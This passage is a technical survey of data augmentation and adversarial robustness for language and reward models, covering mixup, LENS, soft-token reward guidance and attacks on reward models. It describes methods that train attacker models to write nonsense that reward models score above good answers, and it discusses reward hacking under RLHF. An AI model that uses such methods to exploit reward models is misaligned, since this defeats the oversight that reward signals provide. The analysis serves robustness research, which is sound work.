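A robustness test can also produce a non-canonical tokenization by accident. Many attacks optimize a list of tokens directly, whereas a user of a hosted chatbot sends text and the service tokenizes it. If an optimizer settles on "riv" followed by "er", the text is "river", and the service will turn it into the single token "river". The model then receives a different input from the one that caused the failure. The round-trip check converts the tokens to text, tokenizes the text again, and rejects the candidate if the result differs. (Nonsense strings that score well with a reward model need the same check.)

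*AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for testing language models against attacks, tokenizes the entire conversation at once, including the markers that the chat format adds. Earlier tools checked only whether the optimized string kept the same tokens when decoded and tokenized again, but tokens can also merge across the string's edges. If the request ends in "riv" and the string begins with "er", each part keeps its tokens when checked alone, but the tokens change when the two are joined.

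In 3,000 runs of one attack, with 750,000 candidate prompts, the full check rejected 56.4% of candidates as impossible to send as text, and an earlier tool's check rejected 54.7%. The difference is small on average, but it affected 94% of runs and reached 15% of candidates in some cases. It could still matter, because an attack's result is often only its best candidate, and a single impossible one can account for the whole result. Tokenization errors can also hide real failures. The toolbox corrected them along with other problems, such as misplaced spaces, and this raised the attack's success rate by up to 28% on some models.

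Wolf and colleagues' retokenized requests fail the round-trip check by definition. The 0.400 figure therefore applies to someone who can choose the tokens, either by downloading the model or by using a service that accepts token IDs. A chatbot that accepts only text would undo the attack before the request reached the model. The misspelled requests pass the check, so ordinary users could trigger the failures measured by the 0.195 figure.

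## Training on interpolated and synthetic examples

Retokenizing a prompt doesn't change its correct answer, so a developer can reuse the old label. Other methods create a new training example and calculate a label for it. If the calculation is wrong, the model learns from a false label. When the example is a vector, nobody can check the label by reading the example.

### Mixup

Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, proposed the best-known of these methods, mainly for image classifiers. It draws two random training examples, x₁ with label y₁ and x₂ with label y₂, and trains the model on

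new input = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂

new label = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂

With λ = 0.7, blending a photo of a cat with a photo of a dog gives a double exposure labeled 70% cat and 30% dog.

The weight λ comes from a Beta(α, α) distribution, which is symmetric between 0 and 1. At α = 1, all weights are equally likely. As α approaches zero, nearly every weight is close to 0 or 1, and mixup becomes ordinary training. Large values of α make most blends nearly even. On ImageNet, a large set of photos, values of α between 0.1 and 0.4 improved accuracy, while large values caused underfitting.

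Ordinary training minimizes the average loss on the training examples alone. A large network can do this by memorizing them, and may then behave erratically on anything slightly different. An older remedy is to also train on slight variations of each example, such as rotated or noisy copies, which keep the original label. Mixup extends this idea by training on blends of two examples, which can come from different classes, and blending their labels in the same proportion. This trains the model to change its prediction linearly between the two examples. Blending only examples with the same label did not give the same gains.

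On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, mixup cut one network's error rate from 25.6% to 21.1%. It also made networks less prone to memorizing wrong labels. When Zhang and colleagues randomized half the labels in a similar dataset, the final error was 44.6% with ordinary training and 12.7% with mixup. Mixup raised one small speech network's error from 10.3% to 11.3%. The test images and recordings were unblended, so what the networks learned from blends carried over to natural inputs.

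### Ways to blend text

Averaging pixels with brightness 100 and 200 gives a pixel with brightness 150, but averaging tokens 100 and 200 gives token 150, which is unrelated to either. Sentences also differ in length, so their tokens don't line up.

*LINDA* (Kim, Jeong and Cho, 2021) reviews earlier methods of mixing two sentences. Some padded the shorter sentence with blanks before mixing the words. Others blended the activations for each word, or a single vector for each sentence. A fourth spliced words from one sentence into another, choosing them by how much they affected a classifier's output. Kim and colleagues object that it is unclear what a blank means, or whether blending word vectors blends the meanings of sentences.

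LINDA trains a model to write a sentence that blends two others. An encoder turns each original sentence into a sequence of vectors, and a resampling step brings both sequences to the same length. For an even blend, sentences of five and three tokens become four vectors each. LINDA then averages the vectors, and a decoder writes text from the result. There are no examples of correct blends to train on, so the targets are the two original sentences, each weighted by its share of the blend.

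A decoder could satisfy this objective by always reproducing one original or the other. To discourage that, Kim and colleagues hide a tenth of the input words, add a little noise to the vectors, and penalize long vectors. This packs the sentence vectors close together, so a point between two of them is likely to be near other usable sentences.

After training on a million sentence pairs from Wikipedia, LINDA blended "The plot is both contrived and cliched" with a favourable remark about another film to produce "The plot is both perfect and cliched in its message." When both inputs were ungrammatical fragments of film reviews, it instead generated a fluent statement about a film's release dates.

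Kim and colleagues used the blends to train BERT-base, a small language model often used for classification. On a task with 47 types of question, accuracy rose from 87.9% to 91.6%, while blending sentence vectors lowered it to 86.4%. Randomly replacing, inserting, swapping and deleting words raised accuracy to 90.6%, so most of the gain didn't require interpolation. With five labeled film reviews per class, LINDA raised accuracy from 61.8% to 67.3%, but with the full training set accuracy rose only from 89.2% to 89.3%. These figures are somewhat biased toward LINDA, because Kim and colleagues tried three ways of labeling its sentences and reported the best result.

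### When a blend lands on a real example

Blending an image of a handwritten 1 with one of a 5 can produce something that looks like an 8. Mixup labels it half 1 and half 5, which contradicts the labels on real 8s in the training data. Guo, Mao and Zhang (2018), in *MixUp as Locally Linear Out-Of-Manifold Regularization*, call this manifold intrusion.

Mixup can give a blended input a label that conflicts with a real example. Suppose there are positive examples at −1 and 1 on a line and a negative example at 0. An even blend of the two positives lands at 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 1 = 0. Mixup labels this blend 100% positive because both original examples are positive, but the real example at 0 is negative. If the model sees the blend and the real example equally often, the prediction with the lowest average squared error is 50%, which doesn't help classify the input.

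The conflict also affects nearby points. If all weights are equally likely, a tenth of the blends of the two positives land within 0.1 of the negative, all labeled 100% positive. But a blend of the negative with the positive at 1 that lands at 0.1 is labeled 10% positive.

In *GenLabel*, Sohn, Shang and colleagues (2022) analysed these three points with a simple classifier and calculated its margin, which measures how clearly it separates the classes. Blending every pair gave a margin of 7/16, while blending only examples from different classes gave 1/2, the largest possible. The only intruding blend here comes from two examples of the same class, although Guo and colleagues had expected that allowing such blends would make intrusion rarer.

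Guo and colleagues also prove a more general result about blends of different classes. They assume that every real example belongs to exactly one class. A blend of two classes has a split label, so if the blend is itself a valid example, its label must be wrong. This creates a difficulty for methods like LINDA, since the more a blended sentence resembles real text, the more likely it is to have a single correct label that mixup doesn't give it. (A film review can be truly mixed, so the assumption suits some tasks better than others.)

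Sohn and colleagues tested the effect of intrusion on 38 small datasets, counting a blend as intruding if the nearest real example belonged to neither parent's class. Removing those blends improved accuracy on 24 datasets. Mixup can do much more damage on artificial data. For example, it lowered accuracy by about 34 percentage points on a dataset of points arranged in circles.

Several methods address this problem. *GenLabel* estimates how likely each class is to produce the blended point and relabels the blend accordingly. *Preventing Manifold Intrusion with Locality* (2022) gives less weight to blends of distant examples, which would help in the line example because the two positives are twice as far from each other as from the negative. Guo and colleagues' method, AdaMixUp, trains two extra networks. *An overview of mixing augmentation methods and augmentation strategies* (2021) explains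 that one proposes the blending weights and the other predicts whether the result will intrude.

### Reading a blended sentence

Intrusion is easy to see in blended images but hard to see in blended sentence vectors, which are lists of numbers. *inversedMixup* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes these vectors readable. It trains an adapter to convert BERT's sentence vectors into input vectors for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which then writes a sentence from them.

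A classifier had to sort questions by the type of answer. An even blend of "What is the Milky Way?" (a description) and "What year was Mercury discovered?" (a number) became "What is the name of this planet?", whose correct type is an entity, unlike either original question. This kind of mismatch, called intrusion, was less common when one question dominated the blend, but still occurred at a 90/10 split.

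These sentences show what Llama writes when given the vector. The classifier trained on the vector may treat it differently. Decoding could also introduce errors, since it doesn't always reproduce even unblended sentences word for word. The examples make intrusion in text plausible but don't show how often it misleads a classifier.

The table below gives BERT's percentage accuracy, averaged over ten runs. Plain mixup blends the vectors and the labels. *inversedMixup* adds the decoded sentences to the training data, with labels that Llama assigns based on those sentences.

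| Dataset | Labeled examples | No blending | Plain mixup | inversedMixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo (topics) | 1 per class | 47.7 | 51.6 | 54.9 |
| Yahoo (topics) | 5,000 in total | 69.1 | 67.9 | 70.3 |
| TREC (question types) | 1 per class | 36.8 | 37.7 | 41.6 |
| TREC (question types) | 4,906 in total | 96.0 | 95.7 | 96.5 |
| AG News (topics) | 1 per class | 70.1 | 76.4 | 77.7 |
| AG News (topics) | 5,000 in total | 90.0 | 89.0 | 89.7 |

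Plain mixup helped when labeled examples were scarce and slightly hurt when there were thousands. The single-example results vary by several points between runs, but the pattern makes sense. Even a roughly labeled blend adds information when there are only a handful of examples. Thousands of real examples already provide much of that information, and wrong labels then do more harm.

Kong and colleagues found that Llama's labels worked better than blended labels at every blending weight they tried. This fits their view that intrusion was causing errors. But Llama also contains a lot of information about topics and questions that BERT would not learn from a few examples, which may explain some of the gain.

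### Mixup in large language models

Mixup is less common in models that generate text. In *The Art of Mixology*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) attribute this to each predicted token's dependence on everything before it, so blending two passages can corrupt the context needed to predict the next token.

*SFTMix* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) avoids much of this problem by blending only at the last layer. The method first trains a reference copy of the model on a set of instructions and responses, and uses that copy's predictions to divide the examples into a confident half and an unconfident half. It then pairs examples from the two halves and, at each position in their responses, blends the last-layer activations and the next-token targets. If the next tokens are "the" and "sales" and λ is 0.8, the target is 80% "the" and 20% "sales". Training adds the loss on these blends, with a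 weight of 0.2, to the usual loss on real text.

The earlier layers process ordinary text, and only the final matrix, which turns activations into token scores, receives a blended vector. The blends still influence the earlier layers during training, because the gradients flow back through those layers.

The method improved three models' scores on two benchmarks judged by GPT-4. After training on 939,000 examples, Llama-3.1-8B scored 6.00 out of 10 on MT-Bench with the blends and 5.61 without them. The average gain on four medical question sets was 1.5 percentage points. As with images, the tests used ordinary inputs.

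Chen and colleagues instead use blends to protect privacy. A client with private training data runs the first and last layers of a model, and a server runs the layers in between. The client uses secret weights to blend the activations for a private text with those for other texts, so the server never receives the private activations alone. The client then unmixes what the server returns. Accuracy stayed close to that of normal training on four classification and four generation tasks.

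The server's layers don't treat a blend as the sum of its parts, so unmixing doesn't recover the private text's activations exactly. The client needs an extra model, trained on public data, to correct the result. Blended vectors do pass through most of the network here, but they are usable only with this correction.

### How a reward model learns

A reward model learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a person or another model has marked one as better. If r(x, y) is the score for response y to prompt x, y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ the rejected one, the usual loss is

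loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference in scores into a probability. If the preferred response scores one point higher, the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the loss is 1.31. Only the difference counts, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing.

Preference labels are expensive, so the usual way to get more is to have a language model write extra responses and a second model rank them. *Limited Preference Data?* (Tao, Du and Li, 2025) introduces LENS, a method that creates preference pairs that exist only as vectors, without generating text.

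LENS starts with real pairs. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct processes each prompt with its response, and the model's last-layer activation, a vector of 4,096 numbers, represents the response in all later steps. The reward model is a small network that turns this vector into a score, so the synthetic vectors never enter the language model.

The next step is to train a variational autoencoder, which consists of two small networks. The encoder compresses the 4,096 numbers into a mean and a variance for each of 16 numbers, and the decoder expands a set of 16 numbers back into 4,096. The training loss has three parts:

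- an error term for the difference between the original vector and its reconstruction
- a term that keeps the 16-number codes close to a standard normal distribution, so that nearby codes decode to similar vectors
- a term that pushes the codes of preferred and rejected responses apart.

LENS makes new vectors by adding random noise with a variance of 0.01 to a response's code, then keeps the most probable of the resulting codes and decodes them. Each noisy copy has the same label, preferred or rejected, as the original response, as in the older kind of neighbourhood. LENS therefore avoids the problems caused by interpolating between distant examples.

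The last step pairs preferred vectors, real or synthetic, with rejected ones. Taken literally, the paper's formula allows any preferred vector to be paired with any rejected one, even if they come from responses to different prompts. A preferred recipe might then count as better than rejected tax advice, though nobody compared the two. Even before adding noise, 1,000 original pairs would give a million possible pairs, nearly all of them across different prompts.

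### The bound on the lost margin

Adding noise could reverse a preference. Tao and colleagues limit this risk with a theorem about an ideal reward model r*, meaning the best one that their small network could represent. For a synthetic pair made from a single original pair, they prove that, with high probability,

synthetic margin ≥ original margin − 2L(Gt + ε)^a

The margin is r*'s score for the preferred vector minus its score for the rejected one. t is a limit on the length of the noise, G is the most the decoder can magnify a change in the code, and ε is the largest reconstruction error. Each vector therefore moves by at most Gt + ε. L and the exponent a, which is at most 1, limit how much r* can change over that distance. The factor of 2 covers the worst case, where the preferred vector's score falls and the rejected one's rises.

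Suppose a = 1, L = 1 and Gt + ε = 0.3. By the theorem, the margin can then shrink by at most 0.6. A clear preference with an original margin of 2 keeps a margin of at least 1.4, but a close one with a margin of 0.5 could fall to −0.1, which would rank the wrong response higher.

With the paper's settings, its formula for t gives a noise length of at most 0.64 with 95% probability. The reconstruction error is harder to bound because the theorem requires the largest error over all responses, whereas Tao and colleagues measured an average on held-out data. The theorem also does not apply to pairs that combine different prompts. r* is a network fitted to people's preferences about text, and synthetic vectors have no text for people to compare, so a positive margin doesn't mean that people would prefer one vector to another.

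A second theorem is meant to show that synthetic pairs reduce the reward model's error once there are enough real pairs to start from. Tao and colleagues put the threshold at about 66, but the proof reverses an inequality. The argument requires

ρN^(0.5 − p) < 1

where N is the number of real pairs and p describes how fast the reconstruction error falls as N grows. Their estimates are p = 0.26 and, from their other constants, ρ ≈ 0.37. The left side therefore grows with N, and the condition holds below about 66 pairs instead of above. At the 1,000 pairs used in the experiments, it is about 1.9. This doesn't mean that the method fails at that size, because the theorem compares upper limits on the error and the actual errors could be far lower. But the case for LENS has to rest on the experiments.

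### What the vectors did for real responses

Tao and colleagues took 1,000 preference pairs from HH-RLHF, a set of conversations rated for helpfulness and harmlessness, and 1,000 from TL;DR, a set of summaries of Reddit posts. They enlarged each set up to eightfold. To test a reward model, they had Llama write 16 responses to each new prompt, used the reward model to choose one, and scored that response with Skywork, a separate reward model trained on much more data. The table gives the average scores.

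| Source of extra pairs | HH-RLHF, none added | HH-RLHF, 8× | TL;DR, none added | TL;DR, 8× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, whole language model trained | 1.49 | 1.93 | 0.69 | 1.23 |
| Text, small network trained | 1.43 | 1.73 | 0.78 | 1.11 |
| Noise added directly to the 4,096 numbers | 1.43 | 1.46 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Vectors drawn from a normal distribution | 1.43 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| LENS | 1.43 | 2.20 | 0.78 | 1.48 |

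The second and last rows give the cleanest comparison, since both train the same kind of small network and differ in where the extra pairs come from. LENS did better on both datasets, even though the text pairs had the advantage of being ranked by a reward model trained on the full datasets, with over 100,000 pairs each. LENS also took less time, at 0.4 hours in total for the eightfold HH-RLHF set, compared with 5.2 hours for text.

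The advantage persisted when Tao and colleagues used the reward models to choose training data. They fine-tuned Llama on the responses selected with each reward model for 1,000 other prompts. GPT-4 preferred the model trained on responses selected using LENS in 61% of comparisons with the model trained on those selected using the text-based reward model.

All the responses in these tests were real text, so the artificial vectors helped the reward model judge ordinary responses. However, the final judges were other models, Skywork and GPT-4, so a preference they share with LENS but not with people would also count as an improvement.

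The two other vector methods in the table show that the kind of vector matters a lot. Adding vectors drawn from a normal distribution made the reward model worse on real responses, and adding more made it worse still. On HH-RLHF, the score fell from 1.43 to 1.23, 1.12 and 0.94 as the set grew to two, four and eight times its original size. Evidently, labels can't be attached to just any vector with roughly the right statistics.

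Adding noise directly to the 4,096 numbers did little. LENS's noise may work better because the decoder has only 16 inputs, so its outputs can vary in only a few directions of the full space. If the decoder has learned the directions in which real responses differ, the noise produces plausible variations instead of random ones.

The score also depended on the amount of noise. With four times the original data, it was 1.63 at a variance of 0.001, 1.96 at 0.01 and 1.51 at 1.0. Tao and colleagues attribute the drop at 1.0 to unrealistic vectors and lost preferences. Even with a good decoder, the labels become less useful as the vectors move further from the data.

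The reward model could also learn a shortcut from the synthetic vectors. The encoder has separate final layers for preferred and rejected responses, and training pushes their codes apart, so the synthetic vectors may contain signs of their label that real responses lack. Tao and colleagues found that pushing the codes apart too strongly lowered scores, and they suspect this made the two vectors in each synthetic pair too easy to tell apart. At the setting they chose, the method still improved results on real responses, even if the vectors contained such signs.

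Choosing among 16 responses is a weak test of a reward model, because an unaltered Llama wrote all of them and none was designed to exploit the reward model's mistakes. A language model trained to maximize the score could find responses that the reward model overrates, and an optimizer working directly on vectors could move them much further from the data than LENS's noise does.

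## Reward models given blended tokens or optimized nonsense

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model writes responses, a reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) treats the language model as an adversary of the reward model. Some methods for raising the score give the reward model soft tokens (blends of real tokens) to get more information out of it. Others search for strings of real tokens and end up with nonsense.

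### Why reward models receive soft tokens

A reward model is usually a language model whose final matrix produces a single score for the whole response. The gradient of that score has a thousand or more numbers for every token position.

Sampling blocks the gradient from the reward model to the language model. Suppose the language model gives token A a probability of 60% and token B 40%, and the program draws A. If A's probability had been 61%, the same draw would still have produced A and the reward model would have given the same score, so the gradient is zero. If the reward model instead receives the blend 0.6A + 0.4B, raising A's share to 61% slightly changes the blend and therefore the score.

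Ordinary RLHF gets around this by sampling many responses and comparing their scores. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients to improve a response while a model is still writing it. The method applies to diffusion language models, which fill in blanks over several passes and, on each pass, compute a probability distribution over tokens for every remaining blank. It adjusts these distributions to raise the reward model's score, and the diffusion model then samples from them.

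### Two kinds of error

Let qₖ be the probability of token k at one blank, Eₖ the reward model's embedding for that token, and e_soft = Σ qₖEₖ the soft token. The reward model learned from real tokens only, so its score may mean little if e_soft is far from all of them. Tejaswi and colleagues call the distance to the nearest token the vocabulary error:

vocabulary error = minₖ ‖e_soft − Eₖ‖

The straight-through estimator keeps this error at zero. It draws a real token, with embedding e_hard, and gives that to the reward model. It then calculates the gradient at e_hard but applies it to the probabilities as if the input had been e_soft. The score is now for a real token, but the gradient comes from one point and the update happens at another. The distance between them is the approximation error:

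approximation error = ‖e_hard − e_soft‖

An earlier method for diffusion models, APS, works this way. Tejaswi and colleagues propose a mixture called EntRGi:

input = (1 − w)e_soft + w·e_hard, with w = H(q) / log K

H(q) is the entropy of the distribution and K is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The weight w is 0 when the model assigns all probability to one token and 1 when it assigns every token equal probability. The approximation error shrinks to w‖e_hard − e_soft‖, and the vocabulary error is at most (1 − w)‖e_hard − e_soft‖.

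The three-token language, with A at (1, 0), B at (0, 1) and C at (−1, 0), shows the effect at a single blank. In the low-entropy case below, the model gives A, B and C probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1%, so w is 0.10. In the high-entropy case, it gives them 40%, 30% and 30%, so w is 0.99. The program draws A in both cases.

| Input | Low entropy: vocabulary error | Low entropy: approximation error | High entropy: vocabulary error | High entropy: approximation error |
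|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft token | 0.032 | 0 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Straight-through | 0 | 0.032 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Mixture | 0.028 | 0.003 | 0.008 | 0.94 |

At low entropy the blend is already almost A, so the choice hardly matters. At high entropy the mixture is nearly the same as straight-through and has nearly all of its approximation error. The mixture divides the gap between the blend and the sampled token into two kinds of error without shrinking it, so the two errors in the bottom row add up to 0.032 at low entropy and 0.95 at high entropy.

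Tejaswi and colleagues accept the large approximation error at uncertain positions to benefit the other positions. The reward model scores the whole response at once, so the gradient at one blank is more reliable if the rest of the sentence is close to real tokens.

The formula uses blends far more with a real vocabulary than in the toy example. For Dream-7B, the main model in the experiments, log K is about 11. An even split between two words has an entropy of only 0.69, so w is 0.06 and the reward model receives about 53% of one word and 47% of the other. Even at entropies of 4 to 6, which the paper calls moderate to high, w is only 0.36 to 0.55.

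### Slopes between tokens

The argument for the mixture depends on the assumption that the reward model's scores become less reliable as its input moves away from the nearest token. This is plausible, but guidance uses the gradient of the score rather than the score itself.

Suppose a reward model gives A a score of 0 and B a score of 1, and let x be B's share of a blend of the two. The average score of text sampled with these probabilities is x, so its slope is 1 and more B is always better. But no training example constrains the reward model's scores for blends. They could follow

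x + 5x(1 − x)

which also gives 0 for A and 1 for B. The slope of this curve is 6 − 10x. When B has 80% of the probability the slope is −2, and an optimizer that followed it would make the better token less likely. Straight-through has the same problem here. It uses a slope of 6 when the program draws A and −4 when it draws B, which averages to −2 again.

Gourevitch, Durmus and colleagues (2026) point out in *Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models* that the true gradient depends only on the scores of real tokens. Two reward functions can give every real token the same score and still have different gradients between tokens. A small vocabulary error therefore doesn't guarantee a useful gradient, and neither does the zero error of straight-through inputs.

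Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Soft-Di[M]O*, analyse soft tokens more favourably in models that generate images from tokens. They prove that the score of a blend differs from the average score of sampled tokens by at most ½L‖Σ‖, where L limits how sharply the score can curve and Σ measures how spread out the likely tokens' embeddings are. The error therefore shrinks towards zero as the model becomes more confident. In the example above, the blend's score is 0.8 too high when B has 80% of the probability and only 0.1 too high at 98%. But the slope at 98% is −3.8, so the slope can mislead even when the score is nearly accurate.

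That example is deliberately extreme, and results vary with real reward functions. Gourevitch and colleagues used straight-through gradients to guide a model that fills in Sudoku grids, with a penalty that squares the errors in how often each digit appears. Straight-through did much worse than methods designed for curved functions. When they guided an image generator with a score for how well the picture matched a caption, straight-through did about as well as the best alternative.

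In *Plug-and-Play Guidance for Discrete Diffusion Models via Gradient-Informed Logit Correction*, Dou, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the score of a DNA-writing model's blended prediction with the average score of the finished sequences. The blend's score was noticeably off even in the last passes. Averaging the scores of 5 to 50 sampled sequences was more accurate, and more samples improved the accuracy further. DNA has only four letters, so a language reward model might behave quite differently.

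### Guiding Dream-7B

Tejaswi and colleagues tested all these inputs on Dream-7B, using prompts from three benchmarks. Dream-7B generated four responses per prompt with each method, and the table gives the average score of the best one. "Best-of-four" means no guidance. The reward model, a 1.7-billion-parameter model from the Skywork family, scored the final text, which contained only real tokens. The two numbers in each pair are for sampling temperatures of 0.1 and 0.7.

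| Method | RewardBench 2 | JudgeBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-four | 0.18 / 2.99 | 0.00 / 1.65 | 3.05 / 5.11 |
| Soft tokens | 2.19 / 3.95 | 0.68 / 2.30 | 3.33 / 5.45 |
| Straight-through | 2.95 / 3.62 | 1.67 / 1.87 | 4.72 / 5.11 |
| Mixture | 3.07 / 3.91 | 1.73 / 2.44 | 4.90 / 5.70 |

Guidance with soft tokens raised the scores of real text in every column, so soft tokens clearly gave useful gradients. Its advantage over best-of-four on RewardBench 2 was largest at the low temperature, partly because the unguided responses there were so similar that the best of the four scored only 0.13 above their average.

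At a temperature of 0.1, straight-through beat soft tokens on all three benchmarks. At 0.7, soft tokens beat straight-through on all three, and did so with two other reward models as well, although several of the gaps are within the noise. Soft tokens have the largest vocabulary error, so the results at 0.7 are hard to explain if distance from the vocabulary is the main problem.

Tejaswi and colleagues did not test their assumption directly. A direct test would give the reward model blends at increasing distances from the nearest token and compare each score with the average score of text sampled from the same probabilities. Their evidence is that soft tokens gave "useful but lower performance", but on RewardBench 2 at 0.7, soft tokens scored higher than the mixture (3.95 compared with 3.91).

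Reversing the weights, so that uncertain positions receive blends and confident ones receive real tokens, lowered the average score on RewardBench 2 from 2.20 to 1.79. This is only weak evidence for the entropy rule's choice of which positions should receive blends. Entropies are usually small compared with log K, so the reversed rule sends nearly pure sampled tokens to the reward model at most positions and should behave much like straight-through, which scored 1.80.

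The reward model that guided the responses also scored them, so some of the gains could come from exploiting its mistakes. Tejaswi and colleagues checked this by having LMUnit, a 72-billion-parameter judge that had no part in the guidance, rate the responses from 1 to 5. LMUnit rated the guided responses slightly higher on RewardBench 2 at a temperature of 0.7, giving 4.22 to both soft tokens and straight-through and 4.25 to the mixture, compared with 4.15 for best-of-four.

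Taking more gradient steps per pass lowered the judge's scores only slightly, and not on every benchmark. Averaged over three reward models, the score on RM-Bench fell from 4.12 at four steps to 4.03 at five. On JudgeBench it fell from 4.02 at three steps to 3.96, and on RewardBench 2 it didn't fall at all. The paper describes a collapse beyond four steps, which is too strong a word for these declines, and interprets it as over-optimization, where the reward keeps rising while true quality falls. But the reward didn't keep rising on RM-Bench, where it dropped from 6.06 to 5.71 with the 1.7-billion-parameter reward model. An optimizer that overshoots would produce the same pattern, and a maximum of five steps is too few to learn much about heavy optimization.

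With three gradient steps per pass, guidance also produced responses at about half the speed of best-of-four. With one step, the speeds were roughly equal, but the advantage in the best score mostly vanished. On 32 prompts, the mixture scored 1.77 against 1.89 for best-of-four with the smallest reward model, and 2.64 against 2.49 with the next larger one. Its average response was still better with both reward models.

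A variation on the experiment suggests that reward models tolerate quite distorted inputs. LLaDA-8B, another diffusion model, shares only about half its vocabulary with the reward models, so Tejaswi and colleagues replaced the missing embeddings with zeros. If B were missing, a blend of 60% A and 40% B would become (0.6, 0), a vector that is too short and has no trace of B. Guidance still helped. With a Llama-based reward model, soft tokens raised the best score on RewardBench 2 from 5.34 to 5.95, and the mixture raised it to 6.40.

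Finally, Tejaswi and colleagues trained diffusion models on the models' own guided responses. On one set of prompts, Dream-7B's reward was 0.90 points higher than after the same number of steps of ordinary reinforcement learning. The artificial inputs affected only which real text the models trained on. But they measured the gain with the same reward model that had supplied the gradients, so a higher reward could mean better writing or better exploitation of the reward model.

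### Training a model to write high-scoring nonsense

Reinforcement learning needs only the reward model's scores, so it can attack the model without soft tokens. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) used it to look for text that is obviously meaningless to a person but scores higher than a good answer.

A language model trained in the usual way starts out writing fluent text and may never write anything very different, so Zhang and colleagues scrambled the vocabulary. Their attacking model writes a response as a list of token numbers, and a program replaces each number with another according to a fixed random table. If the table turns A into C and B into A, the response "A B" becomes "C A". The program converts the result to text and gives it to the reward model with the original prompt. Training then makes the attacking model more likely to write responses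 that score well after scrambling.

In a second version, the attacking model and the reward model have different vocabularies, and the program looks up the attacking model's token numbers in the reward model's vocabulary. This turns a sensible response into nonsense without a random table.

The researchers mainly attacked Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2, and repeated the attack on a related Qwen-based model. They used 100 test prompts with eight responses each. The table gives average scores, followed by the percentage of responses that beat GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

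| Response | Llama-based reward model | Qwen-based reward model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.48 | 8.12 |
| Random strings | −3.42 (0%) | −7.94 (1.0%) |
| Learned nonsense, mismatched vocabulary | 33.64 (97.6%) | 16.86 (97.9%) |
| Learned nonsense, scrambled vocabulary | 43.78 (100%) | 14.81 (92.9%) |

One prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The attacking model's response repeated programming terms such as "Enumeration" and "BrowserAnimationModule" among fragments of several languages. It scored 43.75, while GPT-5's story scored 30.63. Nonsense from the mismatched vocabulary led by 16 points on average. Under the usual loss for reward models, a lead of that size corresponds to odds of about ten million to one that people would prefer the nonsense.

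Two controls show that the reward models did not give text high scores just for being unfamiliar. Random tokens scored far below real answers. The attacking model's scrambled responses also scored poorly before training, averaging −18.15, and only 1.1% of them beat GPT-5. The high scores came from rare strings found through optimization.

The controls don't show which property of those strings the reward model responds to. Learned nonsense is highly repetitive, unlike random strings, so the reward model might be reacting to repetition, to particular tokens or to their exact order. Scoring shuffled copies of the learned strings would help separate these explanations. Zhang and colleagues also trained a separate attacking model for each reward model, so their results don't show whether the same string works on both.

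They tested the effect of length using nonsense from the mismatched vocabulary. The first 1,792 tokens of a response scored about 7 on average, well below GPT-5's answers, while the full 2,048 tokens scored above 30. The high score therefore isn't a sum of contributions from each fragment. Training rewarded only complete responses, so it didn't push the attacking model to make the earlier parts score well.

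The strings pass the round-trip check because the reward model scores the decoded text. Anyone who can send text to the reward model could submit them. A filter could remove some, such as an example full of reserved markers from Llama's vocabulary, but the one about the dog is mostly ordinary programming terms and word fragments.

### Would ordinary training find it?

RLHF normally maximizes

reward − β × KL

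where KL measures how far the language model has drifted from its starting point. It is the average, over the model's responses, of the logarithm of how much more likely each response has become. Zhang and colleagues set β to zero, so their attacking model could drift as far as it liked at no cost.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose β is 0.01 and the model has drifted by an average of 1 nat per token. A response of 2,048 tokens then costs about 20 points. The best nonsense beat GPT-5's answers by 26 points on average, so it would still come out ahead. At 2 nats per token the penalty is 41 points, and the nonsense loses. Random strings would cost more than 10 nats per token, but repetitive ones cost less, because a language model can predict a phrase that it has already seen many times. (The scores of different reward models have different scales, so 0.01 is a strong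 penalty for some and a weak one for others.)

Starting from a fluent model probably protects ordinary training more than the penalty does. A fluent model gets decent scores from the beginning. To reach high-scoring nonsense, it would have to pass through partly garbled text, and most garbled text seems to score badly. Each update favours the better responses in the current batch, so training has no gradual path to the nonsense. Scrambling the vocabulary removes this barrier, because every response is nonsense from the first step and the attacking model has no decent scores to give up. The experiment therefore proves that leading reward models contain enormous errors, but not that RLHF would reach these particular ones.

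Removing the penalty causes other problems, even when the vocabulary isn't scrambled. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) trained small models to summarize Reddit posts. In place of human judgement, they used the score from a larger reward model, which they call the true reward. With β at 0.001, the true reward collapsed. Even at 0.01, a billion-parameter model's true reward peaked partway through ordinary training and then fell, while the score it was trained on kept rising.

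### Adversarial examples closer to ordinary text

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, had already used reinforcement learning to attack reward models, without scrambling anything. Their method, Adv-RM, uses a second reward model to tell a good response from one that merely fools the target. If R₁ is the target's score and R₂ the second model's, the attacking model earns

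R₁ − λR₂

provided that R₁ is higher than the average score of ordinary responses to the same prompt. Otherwise it earns R₁ minus a large constant. The weight λ is usually above 1. With λ = 2, a good response that scores 1 with both models earns −1, while a response that scores 1 with the target and −2 with the other earns 5.

This approach treats disagreement between reward models as a sign of poor quality. Bukharin and colleagues checked that assumption in a simulation where a 70-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human judgement. Among ordinary responses, disagreement had almost no correlation with quality (−0.05). Among the attacking model's responses, where disagreement was much larger, the correlation was −0.70. Disagreement is therefore useful for finding bad responses but a poor way to rank ordinary ones.

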